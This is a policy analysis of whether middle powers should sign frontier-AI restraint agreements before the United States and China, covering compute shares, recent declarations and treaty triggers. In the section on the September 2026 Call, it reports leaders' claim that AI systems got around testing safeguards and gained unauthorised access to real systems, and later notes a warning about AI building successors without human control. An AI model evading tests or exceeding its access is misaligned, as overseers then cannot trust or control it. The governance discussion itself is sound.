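# Middle powers signing AI restraint agreements before the United States and China

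## Which states are meant, and why they consider signing first

Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of the most capable general-purpose AI models, usually called frontier AI, so an international agreement to restrain these models seems to need both governments. They may take years to agree, or may never agree. One proposal is for a group of other states to sign first, accepting obligations among themselves that grow or take effect as more states join.

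In this debate, restraint means any binding limit on developing or deploying frontier AI, from compulsory testing before a model goes on sale to a halt to all development above a set threshold. Governments have so far signed calls for testing, incident reporting and human oversight, but have not agreed to a halt.

### Who builds frontier AI, and where the chips are

Training and running an AI model takes processing power, or compute, most of which comes from specialised chips in large data centres. These chips are easier to count than talent or know-how because they pass through customs. According to *Geopolitics of AI*, a running collection of estimates from the research group Epoch AI, 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes for itself, which leaves about 18% for all other countries.

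The American share is rising. The United States accounted for 78% of newly acquired compute in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same estimates. China owns more chips than its share of compute suggests, but many are weaker, partly because of American export controls. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

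Countries other than the United States and China host little of the world's AI compute. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, estimates that Europe hosts about 5%. Epoch AI found that Germany, Japan and France, once leaders in high-performance computing, had only marginal roles in AI clusters by May 2025. Even these figures may overstate how much compute these countries control, because some of the data centres in Europe and Asia belong to five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle). Epoch AI estimates that these companies held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

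Middle powers fare slightly better in a count of models. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), an essay on how such states might keep some independence, cites a South Korean ministry's tally of "notable" models from 2025: 59 American, 35 Chinese and eight South Korean. But "notable" is a looser standard than "frontier", and Brookings concedes that the Korean models do not match the best American and Chinese ones. Poleg added up the estimated training compute of the models in Epoch AI's database and found that the United States and China accounted for nearly all of it.

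Other states also can't easily spend enough to compete. Five American technology companies expect to spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it for AI. In July 2026, the European Commission opened a tender offering up to 10 billion euros of public money for up to seven large AI data centres. Brookings reports hopes for a further 20 billion or more from private investors.

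### Middle powers and what they hold

In AI, a middle power is a state that cannot match the United States or China but has enough wealth, industry or diplomatic weight to affect the outcome. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), a Chatham House research paper, applies the term slightly differently, to countries that cannot compete with the two leaders but aim to influence how AI develops and how governments control it. A definition based on aims alone would include almost any state. What each likely signatory holds also matters, because the great powers could easily ignore an agreement among states with nothing to offer.

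Several of them are part of the chip supply chain. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only seller of the machines that print the finest chip patterns. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, but Taiwan might be unable to join a treaty because most governments do not recognise it as a state. South Korea is a leading producer of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI processors depend on, and Japan supplies materials and precision engineering.

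The United Kingdom has expertise in its AI Security Institute, a government body that studies ways to make advanced models more secure. Canada has the AI developer Cohere. In *The Future of Multilateralism* (2026), William Hague, a former British foreign secretary, suggested that other governments might jointly back Cohere or France's Mistral as a hedge against American and Chinese dominance. The European Union has its market, and Brookings notes that access to it has already changed how large American technology companies behave. Singapore offers a diplomatic voice in Southeast Asia. Its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, was the only leader from that region among the first signatories of *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of Finland published in September.

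*AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the AI supply chain into 137 elements and records which ones each country takes part in, either through firms headquartered there or through work done on its territory. Swiss firms take part in nine elements, but Swiss territory hosts only one. Vietnam takes part in one element through its firms and four through work on its territory. Liu and Turobov stress that neither kind of link establishes government control by itself. A Dutch or Taiwanese signature would therefore carry weight only to the extent that the government had the legal power and political will to direct the company.

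### Shared risks, little control

A policy memo from Uppsala University (2026) argues that these states face two bad options. They can adopt foreign frontier AI and depend on whichever governments control it, which exposes them to service restrictions, loss of access to the best models and data theft. Or they can limit adoption and risk falling behind economically and militarily, perhaps permanently. An example of the danger of dependence came in June 2026, when an American export-control directive led the developer Anthropic to suspend two models for all users.

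Most writing on middle powers and AI is about that dependence. Chatham House recommends strategies such as specialising in one part of the supply chain or hedging among several suppliers. These would give a state more control over the AI it uses, but they would not make frontier AI safer, and the state would still be exposed to its risks. Hague mentions Anthropic's model Mythos, which the company says found bugs in every major operating system and web browser. Hague also mentions biological design tools, which someone could misuse to make a deadlier virus. A state that kept foreign AI out of its ministries would still run those operating systems, and its citizens could still catch the virus.

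Capri (2026), in *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?*, explains the failure of the United States and China to restrain military AI as a prisoner's dilemma, in which both would be safer with restraint but each speeds up for fear of the other. Capri concludes that building safety rules now falls to a "reluctant coalition" of middle-tier countries, most of which rely heavily on American technology companies for their critical infrastructure.

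Middle powers also have a reason not to wait for one side to win. Franklin (2026) argues that if the United States reached the most advanced AI first, China would be unlikely to stop. It would more probably hurry to catch up, and a desperate rush is the worst setting for safe development. This is a guess about Chinese behaviour, though a reasonable one, and a middle power that thinks it even possible has reason to want rules that bind both countries.

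### Carney's speech at Davos

Much of the current language comes from an address by Mark Carney, the prime minister of Canada, to the World Economic Forum on 20 January 2026. Carney (2026), in *Davos 2026*, declared a "rupture" in the world order and said that great powers had begun to use tariffs, finance and supply chains as weapons. He argued that great powers can act alone for now because they have the market size, military capacity and leverage to dictate terms. A middle power that negotiates alone with one of them, he said, negotiates from weakness and ends up competing with its peers to be the most accommodating.

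Carney's remedy was "variable geometry", meaning different coalitions for different issues, each with partners who share enough common ground to act together. His examples ranged from the defence of Ukraine to buyers' clubs for critical minerals. He devoted one sentence to AI policy abroad, saying that Canada was cooperating with like-minded democracies so that it would not be forced to choose "between hegemons and hyper-scalers" (hyperscalers are the giant cloud companies).

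That sentence is about suppliers. Carney proposed no restraint on frontier AI, and people who cite the speech in support of one are extending it. Franklin did so within weeks, asking whether the rift between Washington and its allies might open a way to cooperation on AI safety. Hague borrowed the line about coalitions in an April speech in which he ranked AI as the greatest new challenge facing the world. Carney's speech has critics, but even Internationale Politik's *The Carney Doctrine Needs a Dose of Realism* (2026) judged it by far the best account a Western head of government has yet given of how middle powers can manage.

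Carney also retold Václav Havel's story of the greengrocer who keeps a communist slogan that nobody believes in his shop window, and urged middle powers to create agreements "that function as described". An AI declaration that changed nobody's conduct would not meet that standard. He also said that countries earn the right to take principled stands by making themselves less vulnerable to retaliation. This is uncomfortable advice for a state that depends on American models and chips, since it suggests building alternatives before, or at least while, signing anything Washington dislikes.

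### Declarations, treaties and conditional commitments

A declaration is a public statement of shared aims. It creates no legal duty, though ignoring it may embarrass a government. A treaty is a written agreement that binds states under international law, but signing one is usually only a first step. Most treaties bind a state once it has ratified them, often after a vote in parliament, and once the treaty has entered into force, which usually requires a set number or kind of ratifications. Recent AI texts such as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published by the Government of the Netherlands, are declarations. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention was, as Capri notes, the first legally binding international instrument on AI.

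A conditional commitment is a promise that takes effect, or becomes stricter, only when named others do something comparable. It can form part of a treaty. Suppose twelve states agree to require independent tests, starting immediately, before any frontier model goes on sale in their territory. They also agree to ban training runs above a certain amount of compute once the United States and China accept the same ban. The ban places little burden on the twelve until then, and it lets both governments see what terms are on offer.

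Such a condition partly answers an objection from Hague. He argues that for technologies with military uses, agreements without tough inspection do harm, because well-meaning states restrict themselves while their adversaries ignore the text. He thinks AI is almost impossible to police, since inspectors can count warheads but could not detect a secret AI programme. He therefore prefers shared norms to binding prohibitions. Under the imaginary ban above, the twelve would not be bound until their rivals had accepted the same limit.

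Cheating after that date would remain a problem, so the coalition would still need verification, which means checking through inspection, measurement or records that a party is keeping its promise. Hague may understate how much can be observed. Epoch AI can estimate national shares of compute from customs records, so large purchases of chips leave some trace. But counting chips does not show what anyone is training on them.

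Talk of "control" can obscure the difference between asking for tests and agreeing to a halt. In the September 2026 call published by the President of the Republic of Finland, leaders asked for mandatory testing before deployment, shared reporting of serious incidents and work towards a possible international institution. A company could do everything they asked of companies and keep building larger models. A halt would require it to stop at the threshold, however well its last model had done in the tests.

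A halt among middle powers alone would also have little direct effect, because nearly all frontier training takes place in the United States and China. The benefits of signing first would therefore have to be indirect.

### What signing first might bring

Supporters hope that states with a rich market or a vital stage of the chip supply chain could use it as leverage, by making access conditional on following their rules. Franklin expects developers to accept mandatory rules to keep their customers, whatever the US and Chinese governments think. Supporters also hope that a common text could set a standard for responsible conduct, so that a company that skipped its tests would have to explain why. Early signatories could work out testing methods, inspection routines and legal drafts before anyone urgently needs them, and bilateral arrangements such as the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway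 Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) are a modest start. Having written the first rules, these states might also win a place in later talks, particularly if, as Franklin speculates, a US administration after 2028 wants to repair relations and finds the other major players already backing an agreement.

The two main doubts about signing first are that the United States might retaliate and that signatures may mean little. Brookings expects that even a carefully framed middle-power effort to build industrial AI could bring American threats over advanced chips, cloud contracts and security ties, and restraint would be a much greater provocation. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French group CeSIA raised the second doubt in November 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies signed President Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety.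 In CeSIA's view, the call lacks effective enforcement.

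## What smaller states have signed since 2024, and how much it binds them

CeSIA's complaint about the Paris Call applies to most of what governments have signed on advanced AI. Since 2024 smaller states have signed one treaty and two main declarations, and Britain has proposed another text for 2027. The declarations create no legal duties, and the treaty, which would legally bind its parties, has not entered into force.

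### The Council of Europe's convention on AI

The Council of Europe is a human-rights organisation of 46 member states, separate from the European Union. It opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature on 5 September 2024. In October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 20 states and the EU as signatories. Fifteen of the states are Council members, including the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. The other five are Canada, Israel, Japan, Uruguay and the United States.

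The United States signed the Convention on the day it opened for signature, under President Joe Biden, so the treaty is not solely a middle-power agreement. China has not signed, and neither have South Korea, Singapore or Australia. Germany, France and the Netherlands have not signed separately, but the EU has declared that the Convention will apply throughout its territory in the areas of law it governs.

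Only the EU has ratified the Convention, which it did on 15 May 2026 at a ministerial session in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026). According to the Council of Europe, the Convention takes effect just over three months after five signatories ratify it, at least three of which must be Council members. Four more signatories must therefore ratify, including at least three member states, since the EU is not one. Ratification by Andorra, Liechtenstein, Montenegro and San Marino would be enough. Even if four states ratified in December 2026, the Convention would bind nobody before April 2027. Until it takes effect, signatories have only the general duty in treaty law not to defeat its purpose.

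All the Convention's duties fall on states. Article 3 obliges each party to apply the treaty to AI used by its public authorities and by private firms acting on their behalf. For all other private firms, which include nearly every frontier developer, a party can either apply the Convention's main chapters or take "other appropriate measures" that fit the treaty's purpose. Declarations in the Dutch Treaty Database record different choices. Norway will apply the main chapters to private actors, and the EU will do the same through its AI Act, which it had already passed. Ukraine chose other measures but did not specify them.

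Several of the duties are substantial for a government that takes them seriously. Parties must keep enough documentation for people to challenge decisions that an AI system made about them, and must give those people a way to complain. Where the context calls for it, parties must also ensure that people know they are dealing with a machine. Article 16 requires a system for assessing and reducing risks, including, "where appropriate", tests before a system's first use. It also obliges each party to consider whether certain uses need a moratorium or ban, but this duty covers only uses that the party itself considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, such as some forms of surveillance, and not the building of more capable models.

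The exemptions matter more for frontier AI. A party need not apply the Convention to activities that protect its national security, though those activities must still respect international law. The Convention does not cover national defence. It also excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Most training runs would therefore fall outside the Convention, because the systems being trained are not yet available for use. A halt on development would have to apply at that stage.

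The Convention relies on reports to check compliance. Each party must tell a conference of all the parties what it has done, within two years of joining and periodically afterwards. It must also set up or designate an independent domestic body to oversee compliance. The Convention provides no international inspectors or penalties, and parties are to settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means.

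Even so, this is the only one of the texts that a citizen or a court could rely on. Ratification added little within the EU, which plans to meet its duties towards private firms mainly through a law it already had.

### The Call launched by Norway and Finland

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models on 21 September 2026. The one-page text is much closer to the subject and deals only with the most advanced models. The leaders wrote that capable AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems.

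Sources disagree slightly about how many countries' leaders signed. The launch press release, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), counted 22 leaders from 20 countries. They include Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, and both Finland's president and its prime minister. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counted 21 countries and the Commission. The Call was open to further leaders, which may explain the difference.

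The list of signatories on the Finnish president's page is unusually broad for a text on AI safety. It includes Australia, Canada, Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Singapore and Spain, as well as Kazakhstan, Kenya, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The United States and China did not sign, and several middle powers were also missing at the launch, including the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* reported that France was absent too. Canada and Germany were the only G7 countries to sign.

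In the Call, the leaders ask companies to develop transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation, and to give qualified evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They ask governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation. They also ask members of the United Nations to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed".

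The word "mandatory" is odd in a request to companies, because a test is mandatory only when someone with authority requires it, and the leaders did not promise to pass laws that would. No company signed the Call, and neither did the United States, where most of the developers are based. The leaders addressed their request for a new institution to all UN members, most of which had not signed. Only the request to governments is fully within the signatories' own power, and it is the vaguest of the three. A government could claim to be developing and coordinating standards after a few meetings.

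The passage about thresholds comes closest to a conditional commitment. It describes a level of AI capability that would trigger a meeting, but the leaders did not say where that level should lie or who would measure it. The idea is still useful because a later treaty could adopt the same threshold and attach a duty to it, such as suspending training until the parties have agreed on safeguards. As it stands, the Call is neither binding nor conditional, and nobody is responsible for checking what the signatories do.

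### The Paris Call

Seven weeks later France, which had not joined the September Call, produced its own text. President Macron hosted about 50 leaders, executives and researchers on 9 November 2026, most or all of them by video. The resulting text appeared under two names, the Paris Call and the Paris Declaration, and refers approvingly to the September Call.

The lists differ here too. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The list the Government of the Netherlands published the next day adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, for a total of nine. The Canadian page lists ten companies and four civil society groups, including computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's LawZero. The Dutch page lists nine companies and no civil society groups, and it omits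 Sakana AI, a Japanese developer on the Canadian list, without explanation.

The wording differs slightly between copies. The Dutch copy and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include "verification" among the areas in which the signatories want immediate results, but the Canadian copy lacks the word. In a treaty, states would need to settle a difference like that before signing, because they would otherwise argue over it later.

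The nine companies on the Dutch list are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Google and Meta did not sign, according to Stanciuc, and neither did China. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion, but the United States did not sign. Most of the states behind the September Call are not on the Dutch list either. The exceptions are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway.

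The text is longer than the September Call and more specific about who should do what. Its verbs vary widely in strength, which is easy to miss when reading it through.

| Addressee | Duty | Wording and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Governments, researchers and developers | Build a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks | "Committed", building on existing frameworks, with no deadline |
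| All signatories | Publish non-sensitive test findings in a standard format and create a public repository | "Agree"; the text only suggests what the repository might hold |
| All signatories | Ensure strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise | "Commit", but the text names no standards |
| Governments | Clarify in law who is responsible for large-scale damage | "Recognize the need" |
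| Governments | Give whistleblowers secure and confidential channels | "Commit" |
| Developers | Disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks | "Commit" |
| Developers | Support evaluation by independent experts | "Commit", where appropriate and in line with existing practices |
| Developers | Install mechanisms to shut a model down, including during training and internal use | "Commit", for operations within their control |
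| Developers | Deal with the removal of safeguards from models | "Acknowledge" the risk and the importance of addressing it |
| All signatories | Share timely information on serious incidents | "Recognize the value", and explore whether a new mechanism would help |

The shutdown clause is the most concrete item. It covers training and internal use, whereas the tests proposed in the September Call would take place only before release. But the clause has an obvious gap, because some signatories publish model weights (the files of numbers that make up a trained model) for anyone to download. The developer can't shut down downloaded copies, and under the words "within their control" it doesn't have to try.

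The promise to support independent evaluation is limited to what is consistent with existing practices and arrangements, which weakens it. A company that already lets outsiders test its models before release can carry on as before, and one that allows very little access could argue that this is its existing practice.

The strictest clause on paper calls for "strict compliance" with national safety standards. Companies in the EU already have to follow the AI Act, so the clause repeats a duty they already have. If a country's authorities haven't set any such standards, companies there have nothing to comply with.

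The Paris Call has no ratification clause or entry-into-force condition, names no body to monitor compliance, and contains no duty that depends on what other states do. The Cabinet Office's November statement of intent with Norway ends with a sentence in which the two ministers state that they have created no rights or obligations under international or domestic law. The Paris Call has no such sentence, but its form implies the same thing.

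### Whether soft texts harden

Stanciuc reported CeSIA's verdict that the Paris Call lacks teeth, and noted that the companies had promised shutdown switches and outside testing but no shared risk limits. CeSIA had already sought such limits in September 2025, when it helped to organise the Global Call for AI Red Lines. Supporters of that call asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do, and on enforcement. The Paris Call came out less than two months before that deadline and contains no red lines.

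It is even less demanding in one respect than an earlier voluntary text it cites, whose signatories accepted in principle that some models should not be built. At the Seoul summit of May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risk below them. Each company was to choose its own thresholds, so these were not shared limits either. The 16 included Google and Meta, which stayed out of the Paris Call.

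The usual defence of such texts is that they can lead to binding agreements. *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2000) explains why states often choose non-binding or loosely worded agreements even when they are serious. These agreements are quicker to negotiate and require states to give up less sovereignty. They also suit a subject that nobody understands well yet, because the parties can learn what works before they commit. A state that would refuse a treaty today may sign a declaration, get used to the practice it describes, and accept a treaty later.

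Nuclear accidents are a good example. In January 1985 the International Atomic Energy Agency published voluntary guidelines for how states should tell one another about a radioactive release that might cross a border. In April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, and the Soviet Union announced nothing for two days. Diplomats then turned the guidelines into a binding convention on early notification, which states adopted that September. Both the United States and the Soviet Union signed it. Five months is extremely fast for a treaty, and it was possible partly because the guidelines served as a rough draft.

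Non-binding agreements do not become binding by themselves. In the nuclear case it took a disaster, and in the case of forests it has not happened. Governments at the 1992 Rio summit could not agree on a forest treaty and adopted non-binding principles instead, and more than thirty years later there is still no global treaty.

The nuclear guidelines were also more detailed, covering which events states should report and what information they should share. The Paris Call's signatories agree that it is valuable to share information about serious incidents and to explore whether a cooperation mechanism "would help". If an AI disaster happened next year, diplomats would find little in the Call to copy into a treaty. CeSIA's criticism is therefore stronger against the text's vagueness than against its non-binding form, because a non-binding declaration can still be very useful later if it is precise.

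### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

The newest text, the proposed "Manchester Compact", has not been written yet. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that nations must agree that humans will always keep control of AI. Britain holds the presidency of the G20 group of the largest economies in 2027, and Burnham wants the group to adopt the compact.

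*We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the UK Prime Minister's Office, proposes four guardrails. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, so that governments and the public know about them. Independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing the risks. The public should be confident that AI serves science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

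The guardrails on disclosure and independent checks could become duties for companies, and they closely resemble what leaders asked for in September. The guardrail on human control describes an outcome, and it would need much more drafting before anyone could violate it. A state or company can hardly promise public confidence.

Nobody has signed Burnham's compact, and his office has published no draft. It says the AI Security Institute will publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Shortly before his announcement, Burnham asked Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind what governments should be doing. He has offered the institute's expertise for free to other countries and to the companies. This offer may matter more in the short run than the compact, because a small state without a laboratory cannot check anything by itself.

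Burnham's proposal differs from the other declarations because it would go through the G20, which includes both the United States and China. Norway and Finland, which launched the September Call, are not members, although the EU has a seat. The G20 normally works by consensus, so Burnham would be asking the great powers to agree at the outset, and either could weaken the text. They might not object to much of it, since the G20 adopted non-binding AI principles in 2019, with both of them present, that already included safeguards for human decision-making. A Manchester Compact that only restated the need for human control would add very little to those principles.

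Britain could also go ahead without one of the great powers. In November 2025 the G20 leaders in Johannesburg issued a declaration despite a US boycott of the summit. If the United States refused the compact, Burnham could try to have the G20 issue it anyway, or invite willing members to sign a separate text. Smaller states would then be signing before the United States, but Burnham has proposed neither option.

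### What the governments have said about a pause

None of these texts includes a pause in frontier AI development, and at least one of the governments involved has ruled one out, through the British minister Liz Kendall in April 2026. Burnham sounded far more alarmed in November, when he warned of a "dangerous tipping point" at which AI systems might build their successors without human control. But his four guardrails do not include stopping development, and the announcement from the UK Prime Minister's Office does not mention a pause.

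The Paris Call does mention pauses. The Dutch government's copy gives "restrictions, pauses or shutdowns" as examples of the fail-safe mechanisms that developers should install. These controls apply to a single misbehaving model, so a company could pause one training run under this clause, start a larger one the next day, and still comply. The Convention's moratorium clause is similarly narrow, as it concerns harmful uses.

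The text that leaders signed in September goes no further than testing and oversight, but their silence on a pause should not be read as support or opposition. Some may think a pause is unnecessary. Others may think it is pointless for countries that train almost no frontier models, or may worry about how Washington would respond. Any of these reasons would explain the omission.

Perhaps more surprisingly, no government included a conditional pause in any of these texts, promising to stop once the United States and China do. A minister can make that promise while refusing to stop now, alone. The case for signing first largely depends on such promises.

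### Why easy promises are easy to keep

Some political scientists have long warned against judging treaties by how well states obey them. In the early 1990s, Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that states keep most of their treaty promises most of the time, and that when they fail, it is usually because the text is unclear or they lack the capacity to comply. If they are right, advice and reporting matter more than penalties.

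Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) replied in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* They accepted that compliance was high but disputed what it proved. States choose which treaties to write and join, and they tend to choose ones that require little. A treaty that only requires states to do what they would have done anyway will have an excellent compliance record and no effect. They argued that what matters is the depth of cooperation, meaning how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it. They drew their examples from arms control, trade and the environment.

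Depth creates a problem of its own. The more a state gives up by keeping a promise, the more it gains by quietly breaking it. A very simple version of the reasoning goes as follows. Let *g* be what a party gains from breaking its promise, *p* the chance that others find out, and *L* the loss they can then impose. A self-interested party keeps the promise when

*g* ≤ *p* × *L*

Suppose that skipping a round of safety tests would save a company 10 million dollars, and that outsiders have a one in five chance of noticing. The penalty must then be at least 50 million dollars to remove the incentive to skip the tests. If nobody checks, or if detection has no consequences, the expected penalty is zero, and self-interest will sustain only shallow promises that nobody gains by breaking. Loss of reputation can count as part of the penalty, so a declaration can have some force, but a vague text makes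 it hard to show that anybody has broken it.

Later research tried to measure how much of the compliance comes from selection. Under Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's rules, members can accept a duty not to restrict certain international payments. Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, found that countries which accepted it were less likely to impose restrictions afterwards. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, corrected for signatories' existing inclination to keep payments free, and found that most of the effect disappeared. Simmons and Hopkins (2005) reanalysed the data with another method and still found that the commitment itself changed behaviour. So selection matters, but scholars disagree about how much the commitment itself adds.

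The objection is especially strong for middle powers signing AI agreements. A state with no frontier developer can promise strict control of frontier development and always comply. Sierra Leone, for example, gave up nothing when it signed the Paris Call. Compliance by such states would not be evidence that the agreement had restrained anyone.

### Four tests

This research suggests three questions about any text that smaller states sign. The first is whether it creates a new duty, since a text that repeats existing law or practice has no depth. The second is how much the signer gives up by keeping its promise, which roughly indicates how tempting it would be to break it. The third is how others can check that the signer is complying, because a demanding promise is unlikely to last if they can't.

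A fourth test, the share of the regulated activity that the text covers, is essential here. Downs and colleagues did not need it because they mostly wrote about treaties whose parties carried out the regulated activity. Without that overlap, even an enforced agreement may have no effect, just as a landlocked country could ban deep-sea trawling and pay inspectors to enforce the ban without saving any fish.

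That share is a rough estimate. The percentages in the table are based on Epoch AI's split (82% for the United States and China together, 18% for everybody else) and the Centre for Future Generations' estimate for Europe. They cover all AI compute on a signatory's territory. Frontier training is even more concentrated, so groups of middle powers probably have lower shares of frontier training compute than the table shows.

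| Text | New duty | Cost to the signer | Means of checking | Share of compute under signatories' jurisdiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework Convention | Yes for some states, mostly on their own use of AI; little for the EU, which relies on its AI Act | Moderate for public authorities; low for frontier developers, given the exemption for research | National oversight bodies and reports to the other parties, once in force | None while not in force; perhaps 5–10% if all signatories except the United States ratify, about 80% with it |
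| September 2026 Call | No; requests only | Close to none | None; the leaders suggest exploring an institution that could verify | Perhaps 5–10%, and below 18% in any case |
| Paris Call | A few, chiefly shutdown mechanisms and published test findings | Low for states; some engineering and disclosure costs for companies | Independent evaluation where appropriate; nobody monitors the signatories | Probably under 10%, though some large American companies signed directly |
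| Manchester Compact | Not yet drafted | Unknown | Independent checks on developers proposed, with no details | None yet; at least 82% if every G20 member signed |

No text does well on all four. The Convention does best on duties and checking, but it exempts most of the frontier AI activity that worries people. Its share would jump if the United States ratified, but the US government could still choose "other appropriate measures" for American companies and leave most training runs alone. The Manchester Compact could cover nearly everything, but the two governments with the most to lose would both have to approve the wording, so it may end up requiring very little.

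Letting companies sign the Paris Call extended it to far more of the frontier than its nine government signatories cover. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are American companies, but their promises apply to their models wherever they train them. However, a company can change its mind without asking a parliament, and the three compete with Google, which did not sign. The governments have no agreed way to respond if a company breaks its promises.

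Smaller states could supply part of what is missing without negotiating again. The companies have already committed to strict compliance with whatever safety standards a competent national authority sets or recognises. If Britain, Canada, France and Japan each wrote the same testing standard into law next year, the emptiest clause in the Paris Call would gain some content. The new duty would come from national law, which courts and regulators could enforce, and the companies would find it awkward to object to a rule they had already promised to follow.

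## Treaties that wait for others: conditions for entry into force

None of the texts that smaller states have signed contains a promise that takes effect when the United States or China joins. Diplomats have written such promises into treaties for decades, usually in the last few articles. The wording of those articles helps explain why some treaties took effect within months and one still has not after thirty years.

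### From signature to legal duty

After signing a treaty, a government gets whatever approval its constitution requires. It then gives the state's legal consent by sending a formal document of ratification to the treaty's depositary, often the UN Secretary-General.

A treaty may bind nobody even after some states have ratified it. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which sets the general rules, distinguishes a "contracting State", which has consented to be bound, from a "party", for which the treaty is also in force. If Canada ratified an AI treaty in 2027, it could remain a contracting state for years while it waited for others to ratify. The treaty would enter into force only after it had the required ratifications and a short delay had passed. That delay is 90 days for the nuclear ban treaty and 180 days for the nuclear test ban treaty.

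Some duties can apply before a treaty enters into force. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, a signatory must not defeat a treaty's object and purpose unless it has made clear that it does not intend to join. A state that has ratified has the same duty, provided that entry into force is not "unduly delayed". This is a weak restraint. If a treaty were to cap the size of AI training runs, a signatory that paid a company to finish an enormous run the week before the cap began would arguably breach Article 18, but one that let its companies carry on as usual probably would not. A signatory can also end the duty easily, as the United States did in 2002 when it told the UN that it would not join the International Criminal Court, whose statute it had signed.

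Provisional application is stronger. Under Article 25, states can agree to apply all or part of a treaty before it enters into force, and a state can normally stop by announcing that it does not intend to join. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade governed much of world trade this way from 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995, without ever formally entering into force. Russia signed the Energy Charter Treaty in 1994 and never ratified it, but it had accepted provisional application, and in 2014 a tribunal ordered it to pay about $50 billion to shareholders of the oil company Yukos.

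Signatories can also start building the institutions and equipment a treaty needs before it enters into force. Although the nuclear test ban treaty is not in force, a preparatory commission runs most of its monitoring network. In September 2025, a declaration by the treaty's supporters counted 307 certified facilities, according to the text reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). The facilities send data to a centre in Vienna, and the supporters say the system proved effective with North Korea's six nuclear tests. But inspectors can't demand to visit a suspected test site until the treaty is in force. This limit matters now because President Trump has accused Russia and China of conducting tests, which both deny.

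A drafter who wants a duty to wait for other states can attach the condition either to the entry into force of the whole treaty or to a single chapter. In the first case, the treaty does not take effect until the others ratify, except for any parts the signatories apply provisionally. In the second, the rest of the treaty can bind the early members immediately. The second arrangement is enough for a conditional halt on frontier training.

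### What different triggers have produced

The simplest condition for entry into force is a minimum number of ratifications. Other treaties require ratification by states that account for a set share of the regulated activity, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty requires it from every state on a list.

| Treaty | Trigger | Time from opening for signature to entry into force | The United States and China at that point |
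|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear ban treaty | 50 ratifications | 3 years 4 months | Neither had signed |
| High seas treaty | 60 ratifications | 2 years 4 months | China had ratified; the United States had only signed |
| Montreal Protocol (ozone) | 11 ratifications and two-thirds of 1986 world consumption | 1 year 3 months | The United States had ratified; China had not joined |
| Kyoto Protocol (climate) | 55 ratifications and 55% of industrialised countries' 1990 carbon dioxide emissions | 6 years 11 months | China had ratified, with no emissions target; the United States had refused |
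| Paris Agreement (climate) | 55 ratifications and 55% of world emissions | 6 months | Both had joined |
| Nuclear test ban treaty | All 44 named states | Not in force after 30 years | Both have signed; neither has ratified |

A requirement for a set number of ratifications is easy to meet because every state counts equally. The nuclear ban treaty (TPNW), which outlaws the weapons entirely, received its fiftieth ratification in October 2020 and took effect the following January, as the United Nations' *UN Secretary-General's Spokesman* announced. By November 2026 it had 101 parties and signatories, but Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW* (2026) found no nuclear-armed state among them. The ratification requirement gave those states no power to stop the treaty from taking effect and little reason to join it.

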